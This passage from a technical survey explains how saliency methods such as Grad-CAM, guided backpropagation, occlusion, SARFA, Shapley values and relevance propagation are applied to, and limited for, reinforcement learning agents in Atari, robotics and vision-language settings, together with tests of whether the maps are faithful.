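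De la Cruz and colleagues could not interpret the maps they got from standard Grad-CAM, so they set negative weights to zero before adding up the feature maps, instead of setting negative sums to zero afterwards. This matters when features overlap. If both objects in the earlier example were in the same cell, their contributions to action $a$ would be 2 and −2, so standard Grad-CAM would show 0 there and the modified version would show 2. The modified map therefore shows where helpful features are present, even if unhelpful ones in the same place cancel them out. This can make the map easier to read but less accurate about the action's score.

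Weitkamp and colleagues compared an actor-critic agent at two stages of training. In Pong, the less trained agent followed the ball, and its maps highlighted the ball as the agent moved up to meet it. The fully trained agent had found a shot that won the point every time. It hit the ball once and then retreated to a corner, so it had little reason to follow the ball for most of the round. It won all its games 21 to 0, while the less trained agent won by about 15 points on average.

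In all these comparisons, each network's map explains the action that network preferred, so two maps of the same frame may explain different actions. This could account for some of the contrast between early and late training. Computing both maps for the same action, or the same pair of actions, would remove this ambiguity.

#### Torpedoes and oxygen

Weitkamp and colleagues also used the maps to look for gaps in what their agents had learned. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the player has three torpedoes that are best saved for the boss at the end of a level. The agents fired all of them at the start. To see how the agent would react to unspent torpedoes, one of the researchers played while holding them back. In 219 of 300 frames, the fully trained agent chose a move that would fire a torpedo. Its maps concentrated on the torpedo display in the corner of the screen, even in frames where it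 chose another move. The count is solid evidence that the agent wastes torpedoes. The maps suggest that the display triggers this behaviour, and erasing the display and counting again would test that.

In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface for oxygen and died when its supply ran out. The maps showed no strong response to the oxygen bar, and the researchers suggested that the agent had not connected the bar with the end of the game. The agent's behaviour fits this explanation, but the missing highlight is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rosynski and colleagues later found that Grad-CAM failed to highlight the oxygen bar even for agents that responded to it.

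#### Inverted maps

Some maps highlight the background instead of the objects. Weitkamp and colleagues report this as a failure of their method. In one Pong frame, the map faintly highlighted much of the field but not the ball. Other maps showed a bright vertical bar or seemingly random patches. The researchers speculate that the agent may be calculating trajectories or safe places to go, or that it may have no strong preference among its actions.

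There may be a simpler cause. They replaced the ReLU in step 5 with an ELU, a function that keeps positive values unchanged and maps negative ones to between −1 and 0. They did this because ReLUs can "die", but that is a problem during training, and Grad-CAM involves no training. In the example, the ELU turns the −2 in the sum for action $a$ into about −0.86. If the software then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, the bottom-right object becomes 0 and the two empty cells become 0.30. The object that counts against the action then appears as a dark spot on a brighter background.

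The ELU can't be the whole explanation, because Luo and colleagues used a ReLU and the colours for their drone that never went left were still inverted compared with the good policy, which they called odd. With a ReLU, a map can look inverted if the features that respond to the background have positive weights and those that respond to objects have negative ones. Recomputing the map with the gradient's sign reversed quickly shows whether the dark objects count against the action.

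#### Objects or reasons

Joo and Kim also applied Grad-CAM to Atari agents in a two-page conference paper, *Visualization of deep reinforcement learning using Grad-CAM* (2019). According to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022), their maps generally highlighted the more important parts of the screen, and the pair expected such maps to help experts more than the general public.

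A year later, in *Determining the Possibility of Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Grad-CAM*, Joo and Kim (2020) noted that the convolutional layers had mostly detected objects and asked whether those layers would be useful in other games. They trained an agent on DemonAttack, showed it 1,000 images from each of four other games, and measured how closely its Grad-CAM maps matched the objects on the screen. Phoenix scored 0.62, Pong 0.46, SpaceInvaders 0.32 and Seaquest 0.17. When they reused the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network, the games with higher scores benefited more.

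Four games are too few to validate the measure. But if a map is useful because it finds objects in games that the agent can't play, finding objects is not enough to explain why the agent chose one action over another.

### Four agents in Breakout and Seaquest

Rosynski and colleagues made the most thorough of these early comparisons. They trained four agents:

- a dueling deep Q-network that received four frames
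- a Q-learning agent with attention and a recurrent memory (an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next)
- an actor-critic agent that received three frames
- an actor-critic agent with an LSTM.

The two agents without memory played both Breakout and Seaquest, and the other two played only Seaquest. The Q-learning agent with attention had by far the highest Seaquest score, 9,521 points.

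The researchers compared six kinds of map. Raw pixel gradients were too noisy to be useful. Guided backpropagation, which also traces gradients back to the pixels but blocks negative ones at every ReLU, gave the clearest and most stable results. The other four were Grad-CAM, its product with guided backpropagation, and two new variants of these methods that apply the blocking rule when calculating Grad-CAM's weights.

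#### What Grad-CAM showed and missed

At the first layer, Grad-CAM clearly highlighted the ball and paddle in Breakout and the fish and submarine in Seaquest. At higher layers, the highlights were less precisely placed and the maps were inverted more often. Less trained agents also produced more inverted maps. Multiplying an inverted map by the guided backpropagation output gave an almost useless result, because the map's zeros erased the objects that guided backpropagation had found.

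In Seaquest, Grad-CAM also missed the oxygen bar and the display of collected divers, both of which guided backpropagation showed. In Breakout, it missed the gap at the top of the wall, which guided backpropagation also showed and where the ball can get through and earn many points by bouncing behind the bricks. All of these features sit in a fixed part of the screen. Grad-CAM may have missed them because it averages a feature's gradient over the whole grid, which dilutes the feature's weight if it matters in only a few cells. The researchers did not test this explanation.

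In the actor-critic agent, the actor's pixel gradients were so weak that they had to be multiplied by 250 to be visible, while the critic's were visible without scaling. The actor's gradients would be weak if it assigned nearly all the probability to one action, but the researchers don't identify the cause. Grad-CAM still produced visible maps for the actor. In Seaquest, they clearly showed the fish and the submarine. In Breakout, they were inverted, but Grad-CAM was the only method that showed both the ball and the paddle.

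The most important result was that Rosynski and colleagues found no visible relation between the Grad-CAM map and the chosen action. They had expected the map to emphasise the fish that the submarine was aiming at or avoiding. They suspect that combining all the feature maps makes the differences between ordinary and decisive features very small. The example with two objects suggests another reason. A map for a single action's score includes everything that raises that score, even if it raises the other actions' scores just as much. Rosynski and colleagues did not compute maps for the difference between two scores, which might work better.

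#### Finding errors in the program

The maps worked better for debugging, where most of the useful information came from guided backpropagation. One version of the Q-learning agent with attention scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as much as a similar agent without errors, so its score did not suggest a problem. Maps for its two streams showed that only the advantage stream was learning properly, while the gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic. The researchers traced this to two programming errors: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in the code that merged the two streams.

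Another agent, an actor-critic with bidirectional recurrent layers, failed to learn. The gradients from its output to the image were zero. The researchers checked each layer in turn and found that the first three had begun to learn but the bidirectional ones had not. The agent started learning as soon as they replaced the bidirectional layers with LSTMs. They also used maps to find a mistake in how the program stacked the input frames. Grad-CAM would have been less helpful for the faulty layers because it works only on convolutional layers, while guided backpropagation can start from any layer.

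Guided backpropagation also drew attention to a narrow strategy in Seaquest, where the dueling network had learned to keep its submarine at one depth and shoot whatever appeared to its left or right. Gradients were strong for fish at that depth and almost absent for fish elsewhere. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the agent would cope badly if fish began to arrive from other directions. This is plausible but would need to be tested in a modified game.

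The researchers argue that Grad-CAM is useful because it shows results early. After 325 episodes, when three-quarters of the agent's actions so far had been random, one of the new variants already highlighted the fish, the submarine and the number of lives left. The agent's rewards showed no sign of learning until about episode 1,500. For an agent that takes days to train, this could save a lot of time. However, the researchers did not include an untrained network, and even random filters can respond to the outline of a fish. The random network of de la Cruz and colleagues lit up most of the screen in Pong. That is encouraging, but the agent, game and version of Grad-CAM were all different. Saving a copy of the network before training starts takes almost no effort and would provide the missing comparison.

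## Agents and inputs that Grad-CAM does not fit

The agents in the preceding section received images and chose from a short list of actions, and the researchers could read every weight in their networks. Many other agents don't meet all three conditions. Depending on which is missing, Grad-CAM gives no map, a map too coarse to locate the relevant object, or a map that leaves out half of the reasons. Most alternatives to Grad-CAM need more computation, and some explain a different network from the one that chooses the agent's actions.

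### Inputs that are not images

Grad-CAM needs a layer whose output keeps the image's layout. An agent that reads joint angles, or the lander's eight numbers, normally has only fully connected layers. Every unit in such a layer combines all the inputs, so no unit corresponds to a particular place in an image. Arranging the eight numbers in a small grid wouldn't help, because neighbouring values, such as height and rotation rate, would have no spatial relation.

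Bae, Joo and Kim (2020), in *Visual Analysis of Feature-based Decision-Making Model with Deep Reinforcement learning*, got around this in Lunar Lander by training a second network:

1. They trained an actor-critic agent on the numbers for 10 million frames.
2. They ran the finished agent for 20 episodes and saved the rendered frames together with the agent's action probabilities.
3. They trained a network with four convolutional layers to predict those probabilities from the frames.
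4. They applied Grad-CAM to this second network.

The maps highlighted the craft and the landing flags throughout, and the flatness of the ground once the craft came near it. The original agent can't have based its decisions on the ground, because none of its eight input numbers describes the terrain. The map explains the imitator, which may have used the ground to judge the craft's height. The imitator also lacked the craft's speed, which the agent received as a number but a single still frame doesn't show.

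Bae and colleagues show that the imitator's error fell during training, but they don't report how often it chose the agent's action on new episodes. Readers need at least that figure to judge how closely the imitator matches the agent. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two rely on the same inputs, because Gross and colleagues found that networks can behave identically while relying on different ones.

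#### Shapley values

A list of inputs with a score for each is a more natural explanation for such agents than a picture. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the change in an action's probability. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the probability of an action when only some inputs are known. If $C$ is the set of known inputs, $\tilde\pi(C)$ is the action's average probability over the states that the policy visits and that match the current state on those inputs. The Shapley value of input $i$ out of $n$ is

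$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl[\tilde\pi(C \cup \{i\}) - \tilde\pi(C)\Bigr]$$

This is the average change that the input makes, taken over every order in which someone could reveal the inputs.

Suppose a lander reads only its height and speed, and fires its engine with a probability of 0.9 in the current state. That probability averages 0.2 over all states, 0.3 over states with the same height and 0.4 over states with the same speed. Height adds 0.1 if it is considered first and 0.5 if speed is already known, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.3. Speed adds 0.2 if it is considered first and 0.6 if height is already known, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Together, the two values account for the full 0.7 rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

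Calculating Shapley values exactly takes an average over states for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets, the lander's eight have 256, and a robot with 30 joint readings has over a billion. Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, therefore trains two networks to estimate the averages and the Shapley values. The first receives states with some inputs replaced by an impossible value, and predicts the action's probability. Many states look the same once those inputs are hidden, so the network learns the average over them. The second network predicts the Shapley values of all inputs at once. After training, explaining a new state takes only a quick prediction, and both networks can keep learning as the agent changes.

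Beechey and Şimşek prove that the estimates are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution, which nobody can guarantee in practice. A final step adds the same amount to every value to make the total correct, so, as with reward components, a correct total doesn't show that the parts are correct.

Shapley values can also divide the expected return among the inputs, based on how much reward the agent would lose if it had to choose its current action without some of them and acted normally afterwards. An input can have a large effect on the action but none on the return, such as one that decides whether a robot passes a pillar on the left or the right when both routes are equally good. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey (2023) argued that explaining performance is important and overlooked, and that earlier uses of Shapley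 values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete.

Because the averages are taken over states that the policy visits, an input can receive credit even if the network ignores it. If two altimeters always agree and the network uses only one, each gets half the credit. The values measure how informative an input is about the action, not necessarily how the network uses it.

### Grids coarser than the objects

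An agent that does receive images may still shrink them too far. A convolutional layer without padding at the edges turns a side of $n$ cells into $(n - f)/s + 1$ cells, where $f$ is the width of the filter and $s$ is its step. For the Atari network described earlier, this gives:

| Layer | Filter width | Step | Cells per side | Pixels seen by one cell, per side | Distance between neighbouring patches |
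|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9 | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7 | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 | 8 |

Each last-layer cell responds to a patch covering 18% of the image, and neighbouring patches overlap heavily. A ball two pixels wide near the centre of the screen can lie in the patches of 25 of the 49 cells, and any of those cells may respond to it. A bright cell therefore does little to narrow down the ball's position.

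Enlarging the map adds another error. The leftmost cells are computed from pixels 0 to 35, centred on about pixel 18, but ordinary enlargement draws them over pixels 0 to 11, centred on about pixel 6. The leftmost cells therefore appear about 12 pixels too far left and the rightmost about 12 pixels too far right, while the middle ones stay in place. Near the edge of the screen, this shift is several times the width of the ball. Software can avoid it by drawing each cell's value at the centre of the pixels it was computed from.

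#### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the coarse grid by tracing the network's output score, called relevance, back to the pixels. Layer by layer, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, and the shares always add up to the amount divided. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applied LRP to Atari agents, among other networks.

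There are several rules for dividing a unit's relevance among its inputs. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contribute 4, 2 and −1. One common rule counts only positive contributions and gives the inputs 4, 2 and 0. Another doubles the positive shares and assigns negative relevance to the third input, which gives 8, 4 and −6. Both sets add up to 6, but the first rule, like Grad-CAM, does not show that the third input counted against the output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the first rule for Atari games and a custom version of Pong, on the grounds that pixel values and ReLU outputs are never negative.

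The layer nearest the image often has its own rule. Both of these works used one that divides a unit's relevance among the pixels in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of their brightness. This lets a black pixel receive relevance, which it couldn't under a rule based on contributions, because a value of zero contributes nothing.

LRP also avoids the averaging that may have hidden Seaquest's oxygen bar from Grad-CAM. It passes through fully connected layers, so it can score the numbers in a vector. It takes only one backward pass, but the user needs the weights and activations of every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer.

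### Continuous actions

Grad-CAM is meant to explain a score, and a network that controls a throttle or a steering wheel may output only the setting. Grad-CAM can still produce a map for that output, but the map shows which parts of the input raised the value, not why the agent chose it.

Grad-CAM discards negative values, so a single map can leave out inputs that affect a continuous action. For example, a car's steering output might run from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). If an obstacle on the left adds 0.6 and an obstacle on the right subtracts 0.6, the car drives straight, but the map shows only the left obstacle. If left were defined as the positive direction, the map would show only the right one. A second map, for the steering output with its sign reversed, shows the missing obstacle. An agent with several controls needs two maps for each control.

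Another option is to use a critic that estimates a Q-value for each setting in each state. If the critic has its own convolutional layers or shares the actor's, Grad-CAM can target the difference between the Q-values of two settings. The resulting Grad-CAM map explains why the critic gives one setting a higher Q-value than the other, which may differ from why the actor picked its setting.

The designer can also divide each control into a few fixed settings. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) did this in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, where two simulated robot arms, a Fetch and a Jaco, learned to reach a target. The agents saw 64 × 64 colour images, and some also received joint readings. The Fetch could move its gripper in three dimensions, with five settings for each, so its network had 15 action scores, each of which Grad-CAM could use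 as a target. The Jaco had six joints and 30 scores. Its policy chose the setting for each joint independently, so it didn't need a score for each of the 15,625 combinations. Fixed settings make control coarser, and the study didn't test maps for a continuous output.

#### Three maps for a robot arm

Dai and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for each of the Fetch's directions of movement and often found them hard to interpret. They name the mixing of positive and negative contributions as one possible cause. They also tried integrated gradients, the slope-averaging method that Lin and colleagues used to compare two actions. For images, it compares the input $x$ with a baseline image $x'$ and gives pixel $n$ the value

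$$S_n = (x_n - x'_n)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_n}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output. Averaging the slopes matters when an output has levelled off. If brightening a pixel raises the output up to half brightness and has no effect beyond that, the slope at full brightness is zero, although the pixel clearly contributed. Integrated gradients also keep negative values, which suits continuous actions.

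The result depends on the baseline, because a pixel that equals its baseline always gets zero. A black baseline therefore hides black objects. Dai and colleagues found fewer artefacts when they instead used the average of many recorded frames as the baseline, but this hides whatever looks the same in every frame, such as a fixed table.

Their third method was occlusion, which covers one small area at a time and measures how far the network's outputs move:

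$$S_{m,n} = \lVert F(x) - F(x^{\text{occ}}_{m,n}) \rVert$$

Here $x^{\text{occ}}_{m,n}$ is the image with the area around position $(m,n)$ covered. Increases and decreases count equally, as do changes in any of the robot's controls, so the map doesn't show the direction of a change unless the user also records each output separately. When Dai and colleagues blurred the area, some agents responded to the blur as if it were the target. The researchers therefore replaced the area with the same area from the average frame, so that an object seemed to be absent.

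They judged the three methods by eye and preferred occlusion for both robots. This is weak evidence that occlusion is more accurate, and their occlusion maps did not always match the agents' behaviour. A red cube placed near the red target cut the success rate of two kinds of Jaco agent from 99.5% to about 27% and 26%, but the occlusion map highlighted the cube strongly for one kind and barely at all for the other. Part of this mismatch may arise because the maps show only the best of the five agents of each kind, while the success rates cover all five.

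### Agents whose weights are not available

Occlusion has a further advantage, which is that it needs only the network's outputs. Saulières calls methods of this type model-agnostic because they treat the agent as a black box. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced a widely used version for games in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blur one area of the current frame $I_t$ at a time:

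$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \bigl(1 - M(i,j)\bigr) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

$A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M(i,j)$ is a soft round mask that is strongest at position $(i,j)$. The result is blurred around that position and sharp everywhere else. A grey square could look like an object, whereas a blur mainly makes the agent less certain about what is there. The saliency of the position is

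$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I_t) - z(\Phi(I_t,i,j)) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the list of the actor's logits. Using the critic's value in place of the logits gives a separate map of what affects the agent's prospects.

Greydanus and colleagues blurred an 80 × 80 image around every fifth pixel in each direction. One map therefore takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs of the network besides the original one, and a video of 2,000 frames takes over half a million. Grad-CAM needs only two passes per frame, but its map is coarser. The network halves the image's width and height four times, so Grad-CAM has only 5 × 5 cells to work from in the last convolutional layer. The blur mask is about 12 pixels wide at half its strength, which limits the detail of the blur map too.

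The maps helped the researchers investigate an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. They showed that the agent responded to the corridors, which change in appearance as Ms. Pac-Man eats the dots, but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they found that being caught by a ghost brought a reward of zero. That suggested why the agent had not learned about the ghosts, which the maps alone did not show.

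#### Effects specific to one action

The blur formula adds up the squared changes in all the logits. If blurring an area raises each of four logits by 2, the area's saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 8$, even though the action probabilities stay the same. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in chess. The chess program Stockfish moved a bishop to trap the opponent's rook and queen. Stockfish's own queen played no part in the tactic, but earlier methods still highlighted it because losing a queen makes every move worse.

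Their method, SARFA, removes one piece at a time and combines two measures. The first is how much the removal lowers the chosen action's share in a softmax over the Q-values:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ is the position without the piece. The second measure considers only the other actions and compares their softmax shares before and after the removal. The difference between the two sets of shares is their Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D$, which is zero if they are identical. SARFA turns it into a similarity, $K$, and takes the harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low:

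$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose the Q-values of three moves are 2, 1 and 0, and the program picks the first. Removing three different pieces could have these effects:

| Effect of removing the piece | New Q-values | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every move worse | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes only the chosen move worse | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
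| Makes only the second move better | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

SARFA correctly ignores the first piece, which corresponds to the queen. Puri and colleagues also want it to ignore the third, because that piece has no effect on the value of the chosen move. In this example $K$ hardly lowers the score, but the score can fall much further when there are dozens of legal moves, as there usually are in chess.

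The third piece is irrelevant to why the chosen move is good, so a reader asking only that can ignore it. But it is the whole reason the second move is worse, so for a reader asking why the agent chose one move over the other, the difference between the two actions' scores is a better measure.

SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing all Q-values by 100 doesn't change any of the agent's choices, but it shrinks the second piece's $\Delta p$ from 0.45 to 0.004. For an actor-critic agent, using its own action probabilities instead of the softmax over Q-values avoids this problem.

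The method needs no weights or gradients, but it needs a value for every action. If an agent's owner reveals only the action it takes, a tester can record which changes to the input alter that action but cannot detect smaller effects. The method takes one query per piece, so at most 32 in chess. For images, it takes as many queries as any other method that alters one area at a time.

### Agents with memory

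*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that saliency maps cover only the current state and leave out other causes of behaviour, such as the agent's plan or goal. For agents with a recurrent memory, the map can even omit what the agent saw earlier, because the blur method alters only the newest frame and Grad-CAM on the newest feature maps has the same limit.

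The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues had an LSTM, and as the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable opponent and had learned a precise sequence of actions. But the agent may instead have stored the ball's position and speed a few frames earlier, in which case blurring the ball in one frame would have little effect. Blurring it in the last ten frames would help to show whether the agent had memorised a sequence of actions or was remembering the ball.

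Greydanus and colleagues also tested the agent's memory directly by shrinking its values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Dai and colleagues used a more informative test. They fixed the LSTM's memory at its average values and measured how often the robots still reached the target. Averages are safer than zeros, which the rest of the network may never have received as input. Fetch agents trained with constant colours and textures hardly needed their memory, since their success rate fell only from 100% to about 99%. For agents trained with randomly changing visuals and no joint readings, it fell from 98% to 66%. A map of the current frame can therefore be a fairly complete account of the visual input used by the first group,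 but not by the second. The test takes a few runs and is worth doing before making any maps of a recurrent agent, although it doesn't show which earlier frames mattered.

With access to the network, a user can backpropagate the gradient through the agent's memory and compute a Grad-CAM map for each earlier frame. This requires storing the feature maps of all those frames. Without that access, the user can alter earlier frames and replay the episode from there, which multiplies the number of runs. If the user can't save and restore the agent's memory, even testing the newest frame requires a replay from the start for each area they blur.

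### Attention built into the agent

A designer who can change the network can make it produce a saliency map itself. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) does this with an agent called Mask-Attention A3C. The agent computes a mask, which is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies every feature map by it. Where the mask is close to 0, almost nothing reaches the output. The actor and the critic have separate masks, and a single forward pass produces both.

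An ordinary LSTM flattens the image into a list of numbers, which leaves no layout for the mask. Itaya and colleagues therefore also replaced the LSTM with a convolutional LSTM, whose memory is a grid. Their design handles memory and images together, but the mask shows only where information is in the current grid, not when it arrived.

These changes produce a different agent. In Seaquest, the agent with both masks averaged 6,702 points and the one without masks averaged 2,728, because only the masked agent learned to surface for oxygen. With masks, the average rose from 4,573 to 5,314 in Ms. Pac-Man but fell from 662 to 640 in Breakout. These figures come from the best of five training runs, so they don't show how reliably the masks help. Because a modified agent can behave differently from the original, as it did in Seaquest, its masks can't explain the original.

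The actor also has only one mask for all its actions. The mask can indicate that the agent uses the area around a shark, but not whether the shark makes the agent more likely to move left or to fire. A high mask value doesn't guarantee that the area matters, because later layers can still discard the features that the mask passes on.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention throughout. To process an image, they cut it into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly update every token with information from others. A user can arrange the image tokens back into a grid and compute a Grad-CAM map from them. But a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers with a sequence of words, and each new word depends on the words before it as well as on the image.

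Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Saliency-R1* that Grad-CAM and similar methods, built for networks with a single output, are a poor match for models that generate a sequence of words. Because a transformer adds up the contributions of its attention layers, they instead calculate how much each image token adds directly to the logit of the next word, and draw the positive amounts as a map. The model already computes most of the necessary numbers, so the map needs no additional forward or backward pass, but it does need access to the model's internals.

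The shortcut omits indirect effects, in which an image token influences a word through other tokens. Gong and colleagues concede that gradients or perturbations may give more faithful maps, though their maps did better than Grad-CAM's when they deleted the highlighted pixels. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, they also trace one indirect route by multiplying the attention weights from image to reasoning by those from reasoning to answer. A region then gets credit only if it influenced the answer through the written reasoning.

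Their model answers questions about pictures and doesn't act in an environment. With a vision-language agent that writes its actions as text, we would also have to choose which word to explain. If the agent writes "turn left", several options may share the word "turn", and the choice is made at "left". The difference between the logits of "left" and "right" at that point is then the closest equivalent to the difference between two actions' scores in a game.

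Gong and colleagues also used their saliency maps to train the model. They collected 8,080 questions with boxes drawn around the relevant part of each image, and rewarded the model for the share of saliency that fell inside the box. After this training, a highlight in the right place is weaker evidence that the model relied on that region, because the model was rewarded for the highlight itself.

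## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the policy

A highlight on the right object is weak evidence about a policy, even when training has not rewarded the highlight itself. The screen may contain so few objects that almost any method would highlight the right one. Several tests can help distinguish such maps from informative ones. The fastest takes minutes and the slowest can require dozens of trained agents, so it makes sense to run them from fastest to slowest and stop when a map fails.

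### Randomise the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the cheapest test for image classifiers:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image and target score.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
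4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Randomizing all of a trained network's weights erases everything it learned. If the saliency map still resembles the original afterward, the original can't be showing what the network learned.

Grad-CAM's maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted it as passing. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. The researchers compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in an image without a trained network. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this comparison for game-playing agents, and the programming errors they found with guided backpropagation suggest that its maps depend on the network to some degree.

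Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An agent has no labels to shuffle, but a researcher can run a similar test by changing the reward and leaving the screen as it is.

The result can depend on how the tester measures similarity. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when the researchers ranked pixels by absolute value, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the sign. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut for the same reason. By structural similarity, its maps for a large photo classifier stayed about as close to the originals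 as those of guided backpropagation.

The test result also depends on the images. If an image contains only one object, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with both a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer and looked clearly different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

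#### The test on Atari agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applied the randomisation test to four deep Q-networks, one each for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. It compared five methods that alter the image and observe the output: occlusion, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME, and RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and averages the results. It did not include Grad-CAM.

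Over 1,000 states per game, most methods produced clearly different maps once the weights were random. The main exception was the blurring method, whose maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the choice of action.

This happened because the method's formula combines the changes in all actions' outputs. Combining them probably matters because even a random output layer turns a large change in the last hidden layer into large changes in its outputs, so their total hardly depends on what the output layer learned. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action's output, the maps depended far more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black made almost no difference.

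LIME also scored badly on one of the three similarity measures, but this is probably an artefact. LIME assigns one value to each group of similar neighbouring pixels, and the borders between these groups stay in place whatever the weights are. Using several similarity measures makes such artefacts easier to spot.

Passing the randomisation test is a minimum requirement for a saliency map. A program that placed bright spots according to the digits of the weights would pass without explaining the policy, because its map would change every time the weights were randomised.

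### Insert or delete the marked pixels

A deletion test covers the pixels from the most to the least salient and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with a fully covered image and uncovers the most salient pixels first. Huber and colleagues used insertion because deletion is too similar to how their five methods produce maps. Grad-CAM produces maps without covering pixels, so either test can evaluate them.

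They covered the image with either black, which resembles the background of most Atari games, or random noise. They then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, and recorded the output for the agent's original action at each step. A map's score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better.

The researchers ran the test with two different outputs. One was the action's Q-value, divided by its value for the original image. It largely reflects how good the situation looks to the agent. The other was an estimate of the action's advantage:

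$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions. The advantage is the better measure for explaining a choice, because shared effects cancel out.

To give each method a fair chance, the researchers tried 4,918 parameter settings in total and kept good ones that took no more than three seconds per map. These are some of the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Map | Covering used to make it | Output measured | Test with black | Test with noise |
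|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | Black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA | Blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | None | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion | Black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion | Grey | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | None | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |

In the black test, SARFA had the highest advantage score in every game except Breakout, where a version of LIME won. This fits SARFA's design, which discards effects common to all actions. Huber and colleagues also report that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the game's score display, whereas the other methods' maps regularly did. The display helps predict how well the game is going but need not favour any particular move.

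However, the same SARFA maps did worse than random ones in the noise test. They did better than random ones when made with a blur covering instead of a black one, and occlusion maps showed the same pattern. A good score therefore depends partly on whether the map and the test use compatible coverings. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all the originally tuned methods when the researchers measured the advantage with noise.

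#### Screens that no agent has seen

These reversals are less surprising because the agents were never trained on screens full of noise or black patches. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes valued a fully covered image more highly than the real one. In Frostbite, the occlusion maps averaged 5.65 for the Q-value in the black test, although the curve is defined to end at 1. This suggests that the agent rated many partly covered screens far above the real one. A map can therefore score highly by uncovering pixels that produce a misleading image.

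Work on medical images shows how much the covering can distort a test of Grad-CAM. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They used deletion, so a lower score is better. When they painted patches a black darker than anything in the real scans, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and deleting patches in random order scored 0.355. When they instead blocked the transformer's attention to those patches, which removes them without painting anything, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

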